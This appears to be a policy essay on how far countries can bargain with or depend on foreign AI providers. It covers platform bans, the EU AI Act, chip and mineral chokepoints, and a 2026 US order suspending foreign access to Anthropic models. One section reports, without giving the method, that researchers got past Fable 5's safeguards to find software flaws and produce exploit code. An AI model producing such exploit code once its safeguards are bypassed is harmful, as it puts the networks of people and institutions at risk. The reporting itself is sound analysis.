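OpenAI argues that most countries can't realistically own a frontier model and should aim for well-adapted access instead. It had 18 such national projects by June 2026. Its advice may be good for a school system, but a data centre on national soil gives little security if the only model inside belongs to OpenAI. The company also chose to shelve its planned British data centre project, so a government can lose a "sovereign" project without any order from Washington.

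Smaller suppliers offer more choice but not full independence. India's Sarvam trains models mostly on Indian data and runs them on Indian servers, and several European companies sell cloud services under European law. Most of these suppliers still rely on foreign technology, and Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that in practice sovereignty means spreading dependence across several suppliers. CNAS found similar dependence in government programmes, where about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American.

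The most useful of these purchases may be a data centre whose operators can run any model they like. If it has American chips, stored Chinese weights and local staff, neither Washington nor Beijing could stop the system overnight. They could only refuse to supply the next generation of chips or models. A country with $100 million and enough engineers would therefore be far better protected than one would expect from the platform precedent. A poorer country that can only rent models benefits from lower prices and can choose which of the two governments to depend on.

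## What host governments can force on a foreign provider

A government that cannot replace a foreign service can still fine the provider, make a local representative answer for it in court, or block the service. Social media companies facing these measures weighed the burden of obeying against what they would lose by refusing, mainly their revenue from that country and any property the government could seize.

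American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. A company with no office or bank account in a country can therefore leave a fine there unpaid, unless the government is willing to shut it out of the market.

### Brazil, the EU and the United States as hosts

Brazil showed in 2024 how quickly a ban can work. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X (formerly Twitter) to block accounts that the court accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused, and in August he closed the company's Brazilian office, leaving the court nobody in the country to hold responsible. On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil and threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach it 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The court also took money from the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to pay X's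 fines.

X then met every demand. It blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais ($5 million), and the service returned on 8 October. Brazil was one of X's largest markets, with roughly 20 million users. Brazilians lost little during the six-week suspension because many of them moved to Bluesky or Threads.

The European Union was much slower. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. The Commission objected that X's paid blue check marks misled users about whose identity X had verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. When X challenged the fine in court two months later, the Commission had never tried to block the site.

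In the third case, the United States was the host state and the provider was Chinese. A law passed in April 2024 required American app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and TikTok went offline for less than a day. Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January, repeatedly postponed enforcement. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, so a ban would have been unpopular even though they could watch similar videos on Instagram and YouTube. The Chinese government could also influence the sale, because it controls exports of recommendation algorithms. In January 2026 ByteDance handed the business to a joint venture with mostly American and Emirati investors. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, along with TikTok's American advertising and shopping operations.

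Of the three hosts, the two that got substantial concessions had blocked the service or passed a law to block it. All three were big markets, so the cases cannot show what a small country would have achieved. Turkey's early dispute with YouTube, in which Google let the block stand, suggests it would often have achieved less.

### Retaliation by the home state

A company can also ask its own government for help. Canada had planned to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue from 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada dropped it. *“Reciprocal” Digital Sovereignity* (Munger, 2025) concluded that laws on technology are pointless if governments lack the will to enforce them. As further evidence, it cited a Financial Times report that the Commission had stalled an investigation of X while negotiating with Washington over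 trade.

The Commission fined X five months later, so the delay did not mean it had given in. The American government responded by threatening European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral, and on 23 December it barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

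Brazil faced the harshest retaliation. In July 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50% and imposed financial sanctions on Moraes. The White House objected to the judge's orders to American platforms and to the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and the United States lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

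Trade helps explain why these governments reacted differently. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, the EU about a fifth of those leaving the bloc, and Brazil about an eighth. Hirschman would have expected Canada to give way first. Three cases are too few to prove the point, and a Brazilian court can ignore tariffs more easily than a Canadian finance minister can. But a host that depends on the home state for trade or defence risks more than losing a website when it fines a foreign company.

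In August 2025 Trump extended the threat to AI, warning that countries with digital taxes or rules that discriminated against American companies could face limits on American chip exports as well as tariffs. Washington could also withhold American AI models. It had no comparable threat in disputes over social media, because few governments would have given up a tax to keep Facebook.

### The same threat with a costlier ban

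A threat to ban a service is credible only if the host government would lose less from the ban than it gains from the rule. Otherwise the provider can expect the government to back down. The provider's own loss from a ban is a separate matter, and may be the same for a platform and an AI company.

Suppose a country with a yearly output of $500 billion wants a foreign company to follow a new safety rule. The company earns $60 billion a year worldwide, 2% of it there. Obeying would cost the company $200 million a year, and the government values the rule at $1 billion a year. The table compares a social platform that people can easily replace with AI on which much of the economy runs. The 4% loss comes from the earlier example of exit costs, for the case of heavy use with a good substitute.

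| | Social platform | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's yearly revenue from the host | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Provider's yearly cost of obeying | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Yearly value of the rule to the host | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Host's yearly loss from a ban | $0.1 billion (0.02% of output) | $20 billion (4% of output) |
| Would the host carry out the ban? | Yes | No |
| Provider's best response | Obey | Refuse |

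The AI provider would lose six times as much from a ban as from obeying, yet it can safely refuse. Even a short ban would not help the host much. A ban would cost the host $20 billion a year, so it would cancel a full year's benefit from the rule in less than three weeks. By then the provider would have lost only about $60 million in revenue, less than a third of what obeying costs each year.

Retaliation can also make a platform ban no longer worth carrying out, for example if the home state responded with tariffs that cost the host $2 billion a year.

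The weak point in this example is the 4%, which assumes that substitutes for the banned AI are noticeably worse. If the host bans one American company while its equally good rivals obey the rule, customers can move to the rivals. Programmers who lost Fable 5 in June did almost as well with another Anthropic model. The ban in the example becomes credible once the host's loss falls below 0.2% of output. With such heavy use of AI, substitutes would have to restore more than 99% of what the country would otherwise lose. A government can therefore discipline one AI company fairly easily, but it has little power over several that refuse together, or whose home state forbids them all to comply.

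The calculation also leaves out reputation. A government may carry out a ban that does more harm than the rule is worth, so that other companies take its next threat seriously. Companies also worry that if they accept an expensive rule in one country, twenty others may ask for the same.

### What AI companies earn abroad

The 2% in the example is probably too high for most countries. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reported from Anthropic's share-offering documents that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) put total revenue that year at $4.6 billion, so all foreign customers together paid about $1.5 billion.

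Anthropic has grown a lot since then. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the foreign share stayed at a third, customers abroad paid about $5.7 billion in those three months. That is a lot of money for Anthropic to lose, but any single government controls only part of it. Facebook earned more than half of its revenue abroad in 2021, so foreign governments as a group had more leverage over Facebook than they appear to have over Anthropic.

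A shortage of computing power weakens the hosts further. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If a country had banned Claude, Anthropic could have rented less of this expensive capacity or used it for customers elsewhere. A social platform gains nothing comparable from losing a country. Anthropic's advantage may not last. Rijo also reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If demand fell short of that capacity, every foreign market would matter more to Anthropic.

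Hosts may have more power over the companies that resell the models. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. Both have subsidiaries, data centres and bank accounts around the world, which a court could pursue much as the Brazilian court pursued Starlink's money. Google also sells its own models and earns about half of its revenue outside the United States, mostly from advertising. A government that wanted Google to change Gemini could threaten the rest of Google's business, which is much larger, although its citizens would also lose more if it carried out the threat.

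### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate foreign AI developers. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they built them, give technical information to businesses that build on them, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

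On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to fix it. As a last resort, it can make the developer withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more.

That limit is low for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million, less than it took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The limit will rise next year, since 3% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 comes to about $1 billion. Fines are also slow. The Commission took almost two years to fine X. If an AI case that began in August 2026 took as long, the fine would come in mid-2028, when the model would be badly out of date. An order to withdraw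 a model would be much more powerful than a fine, but it would face the bargaining problem described above.

Most large developers have cooperated so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds both. This cooperation is weak evidence of European power, because the developers were already testing for many of the same risks and publishing the results. The EU has not yet had to use the Act to make a leading company do something very expensive.

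Companies have sometimes held products back when a rule was unclear or would be costly to follow. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023 after questions from the Irish privacy regulator, and similar concerns kept Meta's assistant out of Europe until March 2025. In its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, Meta also denied companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. These disputes were mostly about privacy law that was in force well before the AI Act. Europeans had other models to use in each case, so the delays did them little harm, and Meta and Google had a reason to hurry.

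Companies' threats to leave are not always credible either. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Italy had just shown that a single country could win concessions from OpenAI. During Italy's month-long block of ChatGPT, the company agreed to explain more clearly how it used personal data, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and ask Italian users to confirm their age.

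Smaller markets have also succeeded when the rule was easy to comply with and the service easy to replace. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days X restricted the editing of such images, and both countries restored access within about three weeks. British and Californian authorities were also investigating, so the blocks were not the only pressure on X. But Indonesia lost almost nothing by going without Grok for three weeks, much as Brazil had managed without X.

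### Chips, minerals and electricity

AI depends on a long physical supply network, which gives some countries leverage that no host had over Facebook. Stanford FSI lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as assets a country could use to deter a cut-off. The most powerful assets are further up the network: the machines and factories that make the chips. The times in the table are rough estimates.

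| Asset | Main holder | How soon a refusal would hurt | What restrains the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | A year or more for new machines, months if repairs stopped | ASML needs American components |
| Leading AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Weeks to months | Taiwan needs American weapons and lives off chip exports |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Weeks to months | American troops defend South Korea, and Micron, an American company, also makes this memory |
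| Refined rare earths | China | Weeks to months | Buyers would look for other sources |
| Electricity and land for data centres | Many countries, including the UAE and Brazil | Years for new sites, at once for existing ones | Developers can build elsewhere |

Chatham House calls ASML a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands because no other company makes these machines. But they would give the Dutch government poor leverage in a dispute over AI models. ASML sells to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo would hurt several friendly countries before it affected Anthropic or OpenAI. Those chipmakers already have enough machines to keep making today's chips. ASML also buys its light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and the US government could block their export.

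Taiwan could do far more damage. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that conflict, a blockade or trade restrictions around Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. The Taiwanese government could hardly use this power against the United States, which arms it, but it has tried using it against South Africa, a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was demanding that Taiwan move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, when South Africa asked for talks.

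China is the clearest case of a chokepoint working against Washington. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths, and by early June some carmakers had halted production for lack of rare-earth magnets. In early July the United States lifted its recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a truce in which China agreed to approve more exports. China had other bargaining power, but the speed of the American concession suggests that the magnets mattered a great deal.

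Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. Japan, for example, bought about 90% of its rare earths from China when China held back shipments in 2010, and later cut that share to about 60%. Lithography machines are much harder to replace, but the Dutch government would still have to consider how many billions from America and Asia an embargo would send to ASML's potential rivals.

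More countries have energy and building sites, but these give them less leverage. According to Chatham House, the UAE used its capital, energy and location to win good terms in its partnership with the United States. It did so while the American companies were still looking for sites and money. A government could cut off electricity to a data centre already on its territory, but most AI computing power is in the United States, so most foreign sites are replaceable. A country that switched one off would also have trouble attracting another.

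Most hosts hold none of these assets. The leading chip companies took decades to build their skills and supplier networks, so a country can't quickly copy them to get better terms from OpenAI. More countries have raw minerals, but China refines most of the rare earths, so a country that only mines them has to persuade the refiner as well as its customers. Stanford FSI suggests that India could bargain with its data and Brazil with its energy, but sees no clear leverage for countries without something the United States wants. Kenya has useful Swahili data, though a developer could probably collect much of the same material in Tanzania.

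Countries can also lose potential leverage when foreign companies buy their AI firms. Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people in Britain saw the sale at the time as a compliment to the country's scientists. Chatham House now calls it a major strategic loss and advises governments to give themselves the power to block such purchases.

### Pax Silica and the EU's sovereignty package

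The countries with the strongest assets are mostly American allies, and Washington has been tying them more closely to its supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on chips, critical minerals and other supplies for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first members. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the American government was still restricting their access to Anthropic's best models.

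The timing suggests that Europe did not make its signature conditional on access to the models. It may have had good reasons: European companies also need secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the declaration does not stop the Netherlands from controlling its own exports. But a government that has promised to keep supply chains open will find it harder to threaten to restrict them later. European officials have instead sought a wider technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. In such a dialogue, they could ask for assured access to models in return for help with chips. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU's own legislation was "not up for negotiation", although American officials would have good reason to raise it. The UAE, which had also joined Pax Silica, wanted partners to help design the controls on models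 before Washington imposed them.

Europe is also trying to make itself easier to supply from home. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the United States restricted Fable 5, the Commission proposed a package of laws on what it calls technological sovereignty. PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026) describes its main parts:

- The Cloud and AI Development Act would reserve some sensitive government work for providers that meet European sovereignty requirements, and speed up permits for data centres.
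- A second Chips Act would raise demand for chips made in Europe.
- The EU would aim to at least triple its data-centre capacity by 2030.
- Governments might buy shares in important technology companies.

The Commission says Europe gets more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property from abroad. In the bargaining example, more European capacity would reduce the host's loss from a ban and so make its threats more credible. But Fortune (2026) noted in June that customers who lost confidence in American models could turn to homegrown ones in China, while Europe had "no real answer".

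Reserving government contracts could help sooner, because carrying out the threat would harm the economy less than a full ban. A ministry that refuses to buy from an American cloud company loses that company's service, but businesses and households keep it. The company loses valuable contracts and some prestige. American industry groups have already called the plan "discriminatory", and it gives Washington another reason for tariffs. National governments and the European Parliament must also agree on the proposal, and PYMNTS expects this to delay it until well into 2027.

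### Large markets and ordinary rules

Regulatory pushback should work on AI much as it did on platforms when the host has a large market, the rule costs little to follow, and customers have another supplier. Such rules include those on privacy notices, age checks, sexual images and technical documents. The EU, India, Japan and Brazil can probably enforce them against any one company, and Indonesia's success with Grok suggests that middle-sized markets sometimes can too.

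The precedent is much less reassuring when a government wants a major concession, such as a lower price, a guarantee of continued service or early access to the strongest models. All the leading American companies may have the same reason to refuse, and their government may support them. A country that relies on those models would have more to lose from a confrontation than Brazil had when it blocked X. Even South Korea, whose companies supply much of the world's AI memory, chose a penalty too small to matter much to a large developer. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign developers to appoint a local representative, but the fine for failing to do so is at most 30 million won, about $20,000.

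Countries that pool computing power, as García-Herrero and Dutta propose, could also bargain together, since a provider can ignore Peru more easily than it can ignore all of Latin America. Stanford FSI considers common standards and joint purchasing essential to any shared alternative to American and Chinese technology. But each member would be tempted to let the others bear the consequences of a confrontation, and Washington could offer some of them better terms to leave the group.

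People in small countries can also benefit from rules made elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide because separate versions would cost more. The effect depends on whether a company can separate its markets. YouTube could hide a video in Thailand alone, and an AI developer can add a filter or a privacy setting for one country. But training a separate frontier model for each market would be far too expensive, so a European rule about training data or safety tests could improve the model that a Nairobi hospital uses.

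This effect lasts only as long as companies are unwilling to give up the European market and Europe's government will risk their leaving. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), Bradford argues that the American order of June 2026 revealed how extremely damaging Europe's dependence on frontier AI is. The more damaging that dependence becomes, the less Kenyans can count on European regulators to win improvements that also benefit them.

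## When the home government cuts foreigners off

When Turkey blocked YouTube, Brazil blocked X and Indonesia blocked Grok, the host government stopped a provider that wanted to keep serving the country. In June 2026 the restriction came instead from the provider's home government, when the US ordered Anthropic to stop supplying foreigners with its two best models.

The home government almost never cut foreigners off from a social media site, mainly because it wanted them to use it. In June 2009, during protests over a disputed election in Iran, the State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians could keep posting. In 2022, during another wave of protests, the Treasury widened the exceptions to its sanctions so that companies could offer Iranians more online services. Foreigners who use American AI also give the United States influence, but some of them could use a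 frontier model to break into American computer networks. Washington therefore has a reason to withhold AI that it did not have with Twitter.

### Denial and surveillance

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called a state's use of global networks against others "weaponized interdependence". In many networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect", or monitor the traffic, which they call the "panopticon effect". One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure and a new EU law, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

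A state has to choose between watching foreigners and cutting them off, because it learns nothing from people it has disconnected. The United States chose to watch them on social platforms. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the National Security Agency collected foreigners' messages from Facebook, Google and other companies. AI companies also hold revealing records. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and after the June order it promised to give American officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. This arrangement does not mean that officials read a Nairobi hospital's questions, but Kenya's government has nothing similar.

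*Sovereign by necessity?* applies the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud computers that run them. Losing access to these does less damage than losing access to SWIFT, which has network effects. A bank cut off from SWIFT cannot simply join another network, because the other banks are still on SWIFT.

### From release to return

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

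Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

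Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to an older version, a preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these partners, all US-based companies or federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed the other partners.

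Americans lost Fable 5 too, which probably helped foreigners get it back quickly, because the government had to consider angry American customers as well as the damage to a large American company. But HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order. If it collects this data, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and few American customers would have a reason to object.

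### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department normally controls an export by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

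The order reached foreigners in the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a German engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Germany, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. Nobody had used the rule to control access to an AI model before, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what exactly the government could have been controlling:

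- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer in Jakarta asks a question, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and not the customer.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. A summary of a contract would not qualify.
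- **Any use of the model.** This would cover every foreign customer, but it was the most doubtful of the three.

The doubt arises because the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence ground against every foreigner.

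Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible. The government could argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers and that only a complete ban would stop them. That argument depends on how good the filters were, which the two sides disputed.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could defeat Fable's safeguards and get the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

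Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The Amazon researchers had found flaws and, in one case, got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick could not have withdrawn.

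Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. In its first statement, it had described only minor, already known flaws and had not mentioned the exploit code. But the way the dispute ended supports its account. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If officials had still believed that Fable gave the public a cyberweapon, they would probably have wanted more than a filter. The compromise left customers worse off, because the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

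Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to restrict its next model, so a grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* mentions another reported motive, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

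### Allies ask for a guarantee

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. American and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit that month, but the talks were inconclusive.

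*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the Europeans overreacted. In Reiners's view, the order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, using the only tool officials had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down one of its most profitable companies. This is a good argument about motives, but Reiners also reports that Washington did not give the EU a guarantee of access to American chips and models. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made that the first request when visiting Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains, and came home without even an informal guarantee. If Washington will never use the switch, it would give up very little by guaranteeing access, so the refusal suggests that it wants to keep the option.

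American allies have paid before to protect themselves against an unlikely cut-off. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it can still deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts how Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that British companies including BAE Systems now plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model, though a model needs replacing far more often than a satellite.

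### Access by tiers

The order of June 2026 interrupted a system in which companies decided who could use their most dangerous models. In May, OpenAI offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for vetted defenders of computer networks. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reports that most governments still could not use Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute could test it, but apparently no EU government or company could. Germany's central bank urged European governments to ask for access because several American banks were already getting it.

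After the executive order, the US government became more involved in these choices. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for customers the government had cleared. OpenAI called this voluntary and said it shared names and received feedback. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

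| Model | Who could use it at first | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Vetted defenders, including some in Europe | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies | Anthropic, with government approval |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | A small group of customers | OpenAI, with government clearance |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences | Anthropic |

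Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards, generally available in September. Two days later, OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive uses and opened the stronger functions in stages to defenders in its Daybreak programme, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

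In December 2026 the written rules still barely cover who may use a model. The executive order leaves early government access voluntary, and the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. A new Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November concerns chips and rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement starts at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also formally cancels the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in 2025, but it leaves the department able to send another letter like the one of 12 June.

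The rule makes it harder for some countries to protect themselves against a cut-off. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can, although an Indonesian-owned centre would protect the country better.

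### Earlier cut-offs

The United States had cut foreigners off from software before, usually through sanctions. In July 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea, and some lost access to their private code without warning. GitHub did not obtain a licence to restore full service in Iran until January 2021. In October 2019 Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts within three weeks, then received a licence to keep them open. In both cases ordinary users suffered because of a dispute between governments, and they kept or regained the service because an American company applied for permission.

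Individuals can lose access too. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that the court's "sanctioned official" had been disconnected, but said it had never stopped serving the court itself. By October the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

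Sometimes another government's sanctions lead a company to cut foreigners off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara sued in Delhi.

So sudden cut-offs predate AI, as does the dependence on a company's lawyers to end them. But the earlier cases involved hostile countries or named people and companies, and a cautious Dutch hospital could assume that they would never affect it. The June 2026 order applied to people in every allied country because they were foreigners. Someone relying on the social platform precedent would have expected none of this, so that precedent understates the danger. The sanctions record is a better guide, though it also gives no reason to expect a ban on people in allied countries.

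### Power that nobody uses

Fable 5 has been available since July, but republican philosophers such as Pettit argue that even unused power can dominate people. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree, because the master could turn unkind at any time and the slave has to keep him happy. Pettit concludes that power over other people wrongs them unless they have some control over how it is used.

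The argument applies to AI because the US government can stop foreigners from using American models, and people who have come to depend on those models would lose a lot if it did. They have no vote, and often no court, through which to control the decision, so they are subject to domination even while the models are running. The possibility of a cut-off can affect their behaviour well before one happens. For example, a government might soften its criticism of an American war because its tax office runs on Claude. The United States has reportedly used Ukraine's dependence on the Starlink satellite network as leverage in negotiations without turning it off.

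The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, if the chance of another cut-off is one in a thousand, foreigners have lost almost no freedom. Reiners's argument that Washington has better ways to coerce allies would support a low estimate of that chance. But the probability is hard to estimate because the officials concerned have published no conditions for acting, and it was evidently not close to zero in June 2026.

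Another objection is that any seller may refuse to sell, and nobody thinks a bakery dominates people who would like its bread. The two cases differ in how much the buyer would lose by going without the seller. Few countries would yet lose enough to be in anything like the slave's position, so the argument is mainly a warning about future dependence.

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, written before the June order, criticises the restrictions themselves. "Silicon borders" are the limits a dominant state places on other countries' access to chips, models and cloud services. The essay draws on three philosophers. Aaron James argues that trade should offer fair gains to all participants, so a rule that holds back poor countries needs a justification. Laura Valentini argues that rules which coerce people must be justifiable to them. Charles Beitz argues that economically interdependent countries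 owe each other justice, and the essay extends this to a fair share of essential resources such as AI.

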